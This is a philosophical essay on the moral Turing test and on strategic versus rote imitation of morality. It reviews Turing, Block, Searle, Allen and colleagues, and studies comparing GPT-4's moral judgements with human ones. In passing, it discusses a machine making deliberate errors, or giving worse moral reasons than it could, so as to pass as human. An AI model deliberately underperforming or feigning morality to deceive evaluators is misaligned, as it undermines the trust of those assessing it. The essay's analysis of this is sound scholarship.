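# Moral behaviour and its imitation: whether they can be told apart, and why imitation is harder to define for morality than for thought

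## How imitation came to be used as a test of thought

Two people each find a lost wallet and hand it in with the money still inside. One does it because the wallet belongs to someone else. The other has noticed a camera over the counter and would otherwise have kept the cash. The two acts look the same to an onlooker, yet most people would give the first finder a credit they would deny the second. Philosophers call this credit moral worth, and whether an agent earns it for a right act depends on why the agent did it.

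The contrast belongs to an old problem in ethics. An agent can act and speak as a moral agent would while lacking whatever makes the conduct moral, and it is surprisingly hard to say what is missing. This raises the questions of whether an observer could tell the two finders apart, given enough chances to watch and question them, and why imitation seems harder to define for morality than for thought.

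In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine thinks with whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He rejected defining "machine" and "think" as a way to answer it, because if common usage fixed the meaning of those words, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game.

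The test starts as a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which from their answers. The answers are typed so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If the interrogator asks about his hair, he can say that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

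Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. In the version most later writers discuss, a human of either sex plays against the machine, and the interrogator has to say which player is the machine. Turing also predicts that in about fifty years an average interrogator will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this prediction from the test itself, whose length and pass mark anyone can adjust.

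The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and an addition. The answer to the addition takes thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, which helps a player pass for human. Later in the paper, Turing has the machine make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The players can brag about their "charms, strength or heroism" as much as they please, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration, so the game tests only what they say.

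Turing's best defence of free questioning came in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing answered that this standard, taken strictly, leaves nobody entitled to believe that anyone else thinks. He pointed to a test that people already trust, the viva voce (oral examination), which shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined one for a machine that had written a sonnet opening with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's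 day and a pleasant one, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A candidate who had memorised the poem and a few notes would probably fail at some point, because each question builds on the previous answer.

Turing's list of things that people say no machine will ever do includes "be kind" and "tell right from wrong". He thought such claims came mostly from generalising from the small, single-purpose machines people had seen. He offered no separate test for kindness or for telling right from wrong.

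### What passing would show

Turing called the game a "criterion" for thinking, and commentators have argued ever since about what sort of criterion he meant. There is little doubt that he took success to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in *The Turing Test* (2024), so a machine that thinks might still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

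The most common reading of the test is behaviourist. On this view, thinking is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, as thinkers do. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) develops a careful version of this view in order to attack it. A crude version defines intelligence as passing the test, so the test can never be wrong. Defining it as a disposition to pass is better, since a machine might pass once by luck. But that still leaves too much to the judge, who may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or accept a mindless one. As an example of a mindless machine that people might accept, Block gives a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user mentioned her father, it would ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room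 so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. In his version, conversational intelligence is the disposition to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, whether or not anyone actually says it.

It is less clear whether Turing himself was a behaviourist. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, points out that a behaviourist would have had no use for most of the game's design, which hides a human competitor, requires the machine to deceive, and keeps score by counting the interrogator's mistakes. A behaviourist could simply have set the machine some tasks. Turing also said in a 1952 radio discussion, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

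The main rival is James Moor's inductive reading. *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) treats passing the test as evidence of thinking, not as what constitutes it. Moor compares this to how we come to believe in one another's minds. I take another person to think because a theory about what goes on inside her explains what she does, and I could come to hold the same sort of theory about a computer. Such evidence is open to revision, so if a machine does brilliantly in one game and badly in the next ten, we can withdraw the conclusion we drew from the first.

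Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects that on this reading the test reveals almost nothing about what intelligence is, except that it is some property that success indicates. There is also textual evidence against this reading. In the same radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Turing did not object.

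Proudfoot proposes that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, meaning that whether the concept applies to a thing depends on how people respond to it. The usual example is colour, since on one theory a thing is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal conditions. Her main evidence is a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that our readiness to see it in something depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing. He then described an early form of the game, in which a weak chess player plays either another weak player or a person mechanically following written rules, and may find it hard to tell which. Proudfoot draws from this and the later versions the criterion that a computer thinks if, in the actual world and under unrestricted questioning, it appears intelligent to an average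 interrogator, where "average" excludes experts on machines. Her proposal explains better than its rivals why the game measures the interrogator's response.

Michael Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees with Proudfoot that Turing held a response-dependent view but thinks she attributes the wrong kind to him. Being red may just be a matter of looking red to the right people. People first identified water by its look, feel and taste, but the substance they identified has a hidden nature, H2O, which determines what counts as water. Wheeler thinks Proudfoot is committed to treating intelligence like redness, because she denies that a machine's inner computation could be evidence of intelligence.

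Wheeler sees two difficulties with treating intelligence like redness. The first concerns an expert who refuses to call a program intelligent because he knows how it works. Turing presumably thought that such a person could be mistaken, but if intelligence is like redness, the expert's only mistake is to disagree with a novice. The second is that the account may be circular. We can describe a sensation of red without calling the sensation itself red, but judging something to be intelligent already takes intelligence, so the account seems to presuppose what it should explain. Wheeler claims only that circularity is a threat, and he doesn't explore possible replies. He would instead treat intelligence like water. The interrogator's verdict would then be provisional, and we could withdraw it if the machine turned out to have the wrong sort of inner workings, much as people stop calling something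 gold when they learn it is fool's gold.

I think most readers would agree that Wheeler's version is the more plausible account of intelligence, but it is not obviously the better account of Turing's view, since Newman's remark about going behind the scenes counts against it as much as against Moor's. The readings differ on whether facts about an agent's inner workings could ever overturn a pass. If they could not, Turing's game supplies a performance-based criterion, a rule that decides whether an agent thinks from what it says and does, without looking at how that conduct comes about.

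### Two standard objections

Block objects to any behavioural criterion of intelligence by describing a machine that looks up its replies. An actor can feign pain without feeling any, but a being that could feign intelligence perfectly would seem to need intelligence to do it, so Block wanted a different kind of counterexample. Suppose that programmers store every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass the test, but it only searches a list, and any intelligence its replies display belongs to the people who compiled them. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Critics reply that nobody could build such a machine. Proudfoot reports that Block concedes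 this, granting that the number of strings is "too vast to exist". Newman and Turing had discussed a similar point in 1952: a routine that analysed every variation in chess would take thousands of millions of years to run. The critics' reply defends the game as a practical test of real machines, but it does much less to defend the behaviourist's claim about what intelligence consists in, because even a merely possible counterexample damages that claim.

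The American philosopher John Searle proposed the other objection, the Chinese Room, in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a fluent speaker is answering, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their shape, so running a program can never be enough for understanding. This objection is broader than Block's, which applies only to programs that produce answers in one peculiar way. The best-known reply is that the man is only a component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise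 the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply do not accept this, and the dispute remains unresolved.

### Two senses of "moral" and two ways to imitate

The word "moral" needs clarifying before these arguments can be applied to ethics, just as Block had to clarify "intelligent". In discussions of Turing's game, "intelligent" means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

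"Moral" has the same double use. Sometimes its opposite is "non-moral", and a moral agent is a being whose acts we can judge right or wrong as its own. A murderer is a moral agent in this sense, but a rock that falls on someone's head is not. At other times the opposite is "immoral", and to call someone moral is to say that she is good. Both of the people who handed in wallets are moral agents in the first sense, and we doubt only whether the second finder deserves any praise. If a machine returned a wallet, we would first doubt whether it was the kind of thing that could deserve praise or blame. Anyone designing a test of moral performance, including the moral Turing test that philosophers later modelled on Turing's game, has to be clear about which sense they are testing for.

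Imitation also comes in two forms. Strategic imitation is doing what looks moral because looking moral serves some other aim. The finder who acts for the camera is a strategic imitator, and so is a swindler who keeps small promises so that he can later break a large one. Rote imitation is reproducing moral words or acts without understanding the reasons for them and without any aim to deceive. A small child who says sorry because adults have drilled the word into her is a rote imitator. Block's machine would be one too if its stored conversations were about ethics, because it would print them without understanding them or aiming to deceive anyone.

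Ordinary descriptions of behaviour often include a motive, so they tend to blur the distinction between behaviour and what caused it. Block remarks elsewhere that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. "She gave the wallet back out of honesty" includes a motive that we cannot confirm from the camera's footage.

Turing's viva was meant to catch people who had learned their answers by rote. It would do little to expose the finder who returned the money because he was on camera, since he knows whose money it is and why keeping it would be wrong, and could explain both however long an examiner questioned him.

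## The moral Turing test and what happened when people tried it

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed limiting Turing's game to conversation about morality. Their paper, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, discusses how engineers might give moral behaviour to machines that act on their own and could therefore hurt people. Engineers who try this face disputes that philosophers have never settled. Utilitarians judge an act by how much good it does for everyone it affects. Followers of Immanuel Kant judge it by the principle the agent acts on, so they may condemn a lie that a utilitarian would recommend. If success means satisfying the correct moral theory, nobody can say whether an engineer has succeeded until philosophers agree on the theory.

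Turing avoided defining "think", and Allen and colleagues hoped to avoid settling the disagreement about ethical standards in the same way. In their moral Turing test (MTT), an interrogator questions a person and a machine only about morality. If interrogators cannot identify the machine better than chance, it counts as a moral agent. Interrogators need no theory of ethics, only a sense of how people talk about right and wrong, which a Kantian and a utilitarian can share. But ordinary people hold some terrible moral opinions, and the machine only has to talk as they do. Passing could therefore show at most that the machine is a moral agent, as a murderer is, and not that it is a good one.

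Allen and colleagues saw that their test rewards the ability to give reasons. A Kantian might not mind, since Kant thought that a good agent must reach her decision by the right sort of reasoning. A utilitarian has less reason to care whether an agent can explain a helpful act. The emphasis on reasons also conflicts with common sense, because many people regard young children, and even dogs, as moral agents although they can't explain what they do. The test is also too easy for people who behave badly but talk well. Like Turing's viva, it would not expose the finder who acted for the camera.

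They therefore considered a version based on conduct. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with every clue to their identity removed. At first the judge had to say which agent was the machine, as in Turing's test. But a machine might stand out because it consistently behaved better than a person would, and it seems perverse to fail it for that. In the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), the judge instead says which agent is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than they pick the human.

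An interrogator in the MTT only has to recognise human talk, whereas a judge in the cMTT has to decide which of two acts is worse. A Kantian judge may decide differently from a utilitarian one, so the cMTT reintroduces the disagreement that Allen and colleagues hoped to bypass.

### How the pass rule works

Suppose that judges compare 100 pairs of actions and pick the machine as the less moral agent in 55 of them. If each verdict were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37 per cent of the time (a two-sided p of about 0.37). Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05, so the machine passes.

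If the judges instead compare 1,000 pairs and pick the machine in 550, the proportion is the same, but the machine fails. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times would be this far from an even split only about twice in a thousand such sets of tosses (p is about 0.002).

The machine may be the same in both tests. With 100 pairs, it fails only if judges pick it at least 61 times, so a machine that they would pick 55 per cent of the time in the long run still passes about 87 per cent of the time. A developer can therefore make a pass more likely by running a small test. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and 55 picks out of 100 are compatible with a long-run rate between about 45 and 65 per cent.

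Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheap drug is no worse than an expensive one. They decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, and then require the data to rule out a larger difference. The cMTT could use this rule, although someone would have to decide how much less moral than a person a machine may be.

The rule also counts every pair equally. A machine could keep its promises slightly better than the human in 99 pairs and let a patient die to save electricity in the last one. Judges would pick it as the less moral of the two only once in 100 pairs, so it would pass easily. Allen and colleagues acknowledged that a good overall score could hide acts far worse than the human's, and they considered requiring that the machine never come off worse in any single pair. They thought even this might be too lenient. People lapse more often than they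 like to admit and forgive one another for much of it, but they would probably be less forgiving of a machine whose calculations led to the same harm. A machine may therefore have to behave better than people before anyone accepts it as moral.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, also want robots that outperform people. They say the cMTT aims to establish which agent is "unfailingly more moral", a much stricter standard than the rule Allen and colleagues proposed. But they doubt that a robot could meet it everywhere, because a perfect moral decision would require a complete description of the situation and of every relevant moral rule. Engineers can therefore only build for a restricted domain, and there will probably always be some case outside it in which the robot fails.

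Gerdes and Øhrstrøm nevertheless defend testing performance, because performance is the only evidence we have when we judge one another. They describe how we decide whether someone is virtuous: "she is a generous person because she acts out of generosity". But acting "out of generosity" means acting from a motive, which an onlooker can only infer.

### Judging an action and performing one

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that these tests examine the wrong ability. If an interrogator describes a lie that Mr X told and the machine replies that it was wrong, the machine has attributed a moral property to someone else's action without doing anything right or wrong itself. In their example, a writer at a laptop can correctly say that it was good of Mr X to help Mr Y, but may never help anybody. Arnold and Scheutz had already objected in 2016 that a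 moral test should concern action, while Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test.

The complaint is clearly right about the MTT, which consists only of talk. Thomas and Hussain extend it to the cMTT, which uses descriptions of actions, arguing that a description cannot guarantee that the agent really performs the action when the situation arises. This seems less fair to Allen and colleagues, who specified descriptions of things the agents had actually done. Juries also judge conduct from descriptions, and a trial is still about what the defendant did. The descriptions in a cMTT hide which agent is the machine, but the conduct they describe can still be real.

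Thomas (2023), in *On the criteria of the imitation for the artificial intelligent systems*, distinguishes the subject of a moral attribution, the one being judged, from the ascriber, who makes it. In the MTT the machine is an ascriber when it calls a robber's act wrong, and a subject when the judge assesses it. The two roles are easy to confuse in the later experiments, because participants were asked to rate the character of an author who had only judged other people's behaviour.

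### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

For more than twenty years the MTT remained a thought experiment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of the MTT and the cMTT, neither of which they believed had been tested systematically. The machine they tested was GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) that OpenAI released in March 2023.

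Aharoni and colleagues used ten short accounts of someone behaving badly. Five described moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer to each question. They then gave GPT-4 the same questions, told it to stay under 600 characters because its replies had been much longer than the students', and kept its first answer to each. They also cut phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sets, since GPT-4 began almost every answer that way.

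The student who wrote about the robbery said the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the passer-by's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm.

A sample of 299 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 286 who passed the attention checks. They first read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities, such as which one they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, and could choose "no preference". When Aharoni and colleagues then asked who had written the answers, only seven participants suggested a machine.

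The participants preferred GPT-4. The median participant favoured it by a margin of three pairs out of ten on intelligence, two each on rationality and agreement, and one each on virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and being the better person. The differences in compassion, emotion and bias were not significant. Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, which is right as a measure of how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4. But the typical lean was small, at 1.4 on a scale where 10 would mean choosing GPT-4 every time.

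The participants then learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and they went through the pairs again to identify it. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that they would do no better than chance, but the median participant was right on seven of the ten pairs, and 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for an answer about setting a fire to 82 per cent for one about trying on a shirt in a shop, and was significantly above chance for nine of the ten pairs.

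The participants were right about 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the ten pairs. That is close to the 70 per cent ceiling Turing predicted for his interrogators. Under the MTT's rule, however, it is a clear failure, because 286 people making ten guesses each provide plenty of data to distinguish 71 per cent from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### What gave the machine away

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have failed the identification test because its answers seemed better than the students', but some of their figures count against this. The preference for GPT-4's answers was stronger for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention. If people had identified GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, they should have found it easier to identify in the moral cases, but they were slightly better at identifying it in the conventional ones. The difference in accuracy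 was too small to refute the suggestion, but it doesn't support it.

The participants mostly pointed to style. About 70 per cent said that word choice differed between the human and computer answers, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters against the students' 324. The participants gave these explanations after learning that a computer was involved, so the explanations may be rationalisations. Style may also account for the good ratings, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues. Aharoni and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by noting that readers use an author's choice of words to work out what the author means, so style and content are hard to separate.

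Whatever the explanation, the experiment raises a problem for using "indistinguishable" as the pass mark. The same ten GPT-4 answers failed the identification test but did well enough in the blind ratings for Aharoni and colleagues to say that they met the cMTT's standard. A machine in Turing's game can harmlessly hide its speed at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes. If moral quality really were what exposed GPT-4, the equivalent trick would be to give worse moral reasons than the best it could give. A test that a machine can pass by making its moral judgements worse measures how closely the machine resembles people.

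A defender of the MTT could reply that Turing meant success to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the fact that GPT-4 failed by being too good doesn't show whether it is a moral agent. This seems right, but it means that the MTT also can't show whether the machines Allen and colleagues hoped for, which would behave better than we do, are moral agents.

The blind ratings were not quite a cMTT either, because Allen and colleagues wanted judges to compare the two agents' actions, while these participants compared the agents' comments on other people's actions. Thomas and Hussain's complaint therefore applies fully. When participants called GPT-4's answer the work of a better person, they had no information about how its author behaved.

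Aharoni and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-4 is moral. They raise the possibility that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech meant to persuade by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. For a model that understands and intends nothing, "rote imitation" is probably the better description, because a bullshitter wants something from his audience.

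### Preferring the machine and distrusting it

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked whether people are more or less likely to agree with a moral judgement when they believe a machine wrote it, which Aharoni and colleagues had not asked. They used even older models, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The researchers took sixty scenarios from earlier psychological research. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and the rest were personal ones, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people and the models answered yes or no to each and gave a reason. Another 230 people then read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said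 whether they agreed with the verdict and the reason. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

These raters identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add a few typing errors. Accuracy fell below 60 per cent but stayed above chance. Some of the remaining clues were in the wording. For example, people wrote "I" more often, and the models tended to repeat the question, beginning with "Yes, it is appropriate because".

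On questions without moral content, the raters agreed more with human answers. On personal moral dilemmas they agreed more with the AI's, and on impersonal ones there was no significant difference. Garcia and colleagues think people may value more deliberate reasoning when the stakes are high. Another possibility is that the raters preferred the AI's answers to personal dilemmas partly because they preferred its verdicts. The study's measure of agreement averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reason. The models' verdicts also differed from those of the human respondents, and depended much more on whether a dilemma was personal or impersonal.

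The raters also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them, even though they could prefer the AI's answers to personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but the raters' guesses alone can't establish whether the suspicion or the disagreement came first. People who suspect an AI wrote an answer may become harder to persuade, or people who dislike an answer may decide that an AI must have written it. Garcia and colleagues suggest something close to the second explanation, that people who agree with a judgement may unconsciously credit it to a human. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to tell some readers the source and hide it from others.

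### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) did this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, and chose a stronger human opponent than a first-year student. This was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. They took twenty of these problems and had GPT-4 answer them, after showing it one of Appiah's replies so that the style would be similar. The Times had published all twenty after GPT-4's release, so the model could not simply have memorised the replies.

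In a 2023 pilot study, online participants, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4 without knowing who had written it. Their ratings of the two, on a seven-point scale of usefulness, did not differ significantly. When participants had to choose between the two replies, they chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

The experts chose GPT-4 in 55.5 per cent of cases, which was not significantly different from half. As with the 55 picks out of 100, this does not show that the experts found GPT-4 and Appiah equally good. Only eleven experts took part in this comparison, and the result is compatible with anything from a two-to-one preference for Appiah to a three-to-one preference for GPT-4.

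The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. The first group saw only the problems and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 per cent of the problems. The second group read both replies with their sources labelled and found the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. The third group read the same replies without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7 per cent of the time.

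Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent as people losing their aversion to AI advice once they see how good it is. They admit that the question also changed, from asking whose advice people would prefer to receive to asking which reply was more useful. The gap between the labelled and unlabelled groups is better evidence, because only the label differed. It shows that knowing the source lowers people's opinion of AI advice by about seven percentage points, which supports Garcia and colleagues' claim of a bias, though a modest one.

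Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared Appiah with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on fifty of the column's problems and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The two did not differ significantly in nuance. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of these columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised caution about such findings because the column's problems are so difficult. Dillion and colleagues seem to have grown more cautious too. In the title of their preprint they claimed that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist, but in the published title they claim only that a model "rivals" one in "perceived" expertise.

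The word "perceived" matters because readers can disagree with Appiah without his being wrong. A panel's preference for GPT-4o's advice shows which advice the panel likes, but not whether that advice is better. Allen and colleagues hoped not to need agreement on that sort of question.

### Later models and what raters respond to

These comparisons with Appiah appeared in 2025 and 2026, but the models in them are already old. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which included a somewhat newer model, found a similar pattern outside ethics. Expert raters assessed replies to fifty requests on Reddit for advice about well-being. They preferred the replies of GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular human ones, even though they marked the AI replies as machine-written far more often than the human ones. GPT-5, the newer model, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on almost every measure, so later models do not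 always get better ratings.

Correlation alone can also make a model seem to imitate human moral judgment more closely than it does. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research led by Matthew Grizzard, who compared two OpenAI models' ratings of sixty situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly, meaning that the models put the situations in roughly the same order as people did. But in 52 of the sixty, the model's rating was clearly different from the human average. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

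People also seem to respond to something other than the quality of the reasoning. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice, with or without an argument, on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced their judgement in both cases. If advice without an argument can sway people, their acceptance of a machine's moral opinion is poor evidence that the machine reasons well.

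*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports interviews with people who had compared their own moral decisions with those of an AI model or a group of people. Their impressions of the AI differed widely. Some who dealt with a model designed to reason step by step credited it with better logic and greater ethical literacy than people have. A participant who dealt with a different model called it "simply a soulless machine" that calculates how many people it is more advantageous to save. These impressions don't show what produced the models' answers, which researchers have begun to study with other kinds of tests.

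The experiments by Aharoni, Garcia and Meincke and their colleagues also left out questioning, the part of Turing's game that he relied on most when he defended it. Their judges only read finished passages. A judge who was free to question GPT-4, as Turing's examiner questioned the author of the sonnet, could have asked whether the robbery would still have been wrong if the gun had been a toy or the robber had needed the money for medicine. Aharoni and colleagues expect that a conversation would have made the machine easier to identify, but they did not test whether it would also have changed anyone's opinion of its virtue.

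## Why success at imitating morality is harder to define than success at imitating thought

Suppose that the judges had been free to question GPT-4, and that it had answered every question about the robbery well. In a test of thinking, each good answer would have strengthened its case. In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz argue that a test of morality doesn't work like this, however long the questioning goes on. One way to lay out their argument is as five premises and a conclusion:

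1. Good answers accumulate into evidence that something thinks. Sophisticated reasons for an act do not accumulate in the same way into evidence that an agent is moral, because they may show that the agent is devious.
2. A machine can pretend to be human and still think. But pretending to be human is itself morally questionable.
3. A test of thinking has a start and an end, whereas a moral judgement of an agent covers all of its conduct.
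4. The reasons an agent gives do not settle what it would do, and a description of what it did does not reveal its reasons.
5. One grave failure can change how we see all the good conduct that came before it.
6. Therefore, although we know roughly what it takes to imitate a thinker, the imitation of morality is "wholly indeterminate in terms of what would count".

Arnold and Scheutz conclude that nobody could say what a successful imitation of morality would have to match. This is a stronger claim than that an observer might fail to tell a good agent from a clever fake. A good forgery of a banknote is also hard to detect, but everyone agrees on what the forger is trying to match. Most of Arnold and Scheutz's premises support only the weaker claim, and the stronger one depends on what the machine should copy.

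### Three things a machine could copy

The machine in Turing's game copies an ordinary person. A machine in a moral test could copy the average person, copy a good person, or try to give the right answer. These aims usually lead to the same response in easy cases, such as whether to return a lost wallet, but to different responses in harder ones.

If the brakes fail on a driverless car carrying one passenger, the car might have to either carry straight on and kill five pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill the passenger. *Do androids dream of being good people?* (Génova et al., 2023) mentions a 2016 survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Respondents tended to favour cars that save as many lives as possible, even if that means sacrificing their passengers, but for themselves they preferred cars that protect their passengers no matter what. A car that copies what the average person would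 choose for herself would therefore carry straight on.

A good person might treat her own life differently from someone else's. She might steer into the wall if she were alone in the car, but think she had no right to sacrifice a passenger without asking before they set off. A car that copied her would swerve with a passenger aboard only if the passenger had agreed to it.

Suppose that utilitarians are correct and the right answer is whatever saves the most lives. A car that always gave the right answer would swerve with either passenger aboard, whatever that passenger had said. So the car that copies the average person protects both passengers, the car that copies the good person protects only the one who refused, and the car that gives the right answer protects neither.

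Each of these descriptions is open to dispute. Another good person might swerve without asking anybody, and a follower of Kant would reject the utilitarian answer. Whoever marks the test has to settle these disputes before she can know which car has passed.

The three models exist for thought as well. An ordinary person makes mistakes in arithmetic, a good reasoner makes fewer, and the right answer contains none. Turing's machine copied the ordinary person, errors included. The choice of model mattered little for his question, because a machine that could converse as well as either an ordinary person or a brilliant one would be a good candidate for a thinker. However, the choice matters a great deal if we want to know whether a machine is good.

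The problem is therefore much worse when "moral" means "good" than when it means "being a moral agent". Average people are moral agents, so the average person is a suitable model if we only want to know whether a machine is one. Arnold and Scheutz's conclusion is most convincing for the first sense.

### Why copying the majority is not enough

To explain what goes wrong when a machine copies the average person, Génova and colleagues start with two ways a computer might learn chess. In learning by objective, the computer plays a huge number of games and records which positions led to victory, so it needs a definition of winning. In learning by imitation, it studies the games of grandmasters and copies their moves. It then needs no definition of winning and doesn't even have to distinguish a win from a loss, but somebody has to specify which players are good.

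Choosing whom to imitate is easy in chess, because grandmasters earn their titles through their results. A computer can ignore the aim of the game only because other people used that aim to choose the players it imitates. Nobody has a comparable ranking of moral agents that doesn't already rely on moral judgements.

Génova and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine, an online experiment run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asked people whom a driverless car should hit when it must hit someone, for example a man or a woman, and collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. A program can find a pattern in such answers. In the same way, it could learn to grade school essays if teachers repeatedly told it which of two essays was better, without defining good writing.

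Researchers have to decide whose answers the program should learn from. If they leave out sadists, they are applying a moral standard that they can't have got from the survey. Even then, the remaining people may share a prejudice against some group, and a program that copied them accurately would copy the prejudice. Most of us would call this a fault in the program, even though it had succeeded at imitation.

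Génova and colleagues conclude that the ethical difference between two ways of acting depends on the "reasonableness and good will" of the behaviour, not on how many people behave each way. This is persuasive about copying the majority but less so about copying a good person, which is how many people would say they learned to behave. Génova and colleagues accept that learning by imitation is very human. But a learner who copies a good person must first pick the right person and then work out which parts of her conduct matter. Someone who copied a generous friend by giving the same sum to everybody, for example, would have misunderstood what made her generous.

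The judges' own moral principles also matter, as they do in the cMTT. Génova and colleagues note the same of an "Ethical Turing Test" that other researchers proposed in 2019. Turing's interrogator also uses her own judgement, but fluent speakers agree much more about whether a reply makes sense than about whether an act is wrong.

### Clever reasons and false pretences

A nephew visits his rich aunt every Sunday. If we ask him why, he explains with great insight what loneliness does to old people and how he keeps the visits from feeling like charity. A student who could explain a proof this well would convince us that she understood it. The nephew likewise convinces us that he understands kindness, but not that he is kind, because a man who wanted the aunt's money would find that understanding just as useful. His explanation might even make us more suspicious, because it shows how much thought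 he has given to the visits.

Experiments offer some support for this suspicion. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (2024), which reports five experiments, observers trusted people more if they helped without first considering what they stood to lose. Someone who stops to work that out may seem to be helping for personal gain. But the paper also describes earlier research in which people were more likely to help without this calculation when others were watching, so a strategic imitator can learn to help without hesitating.

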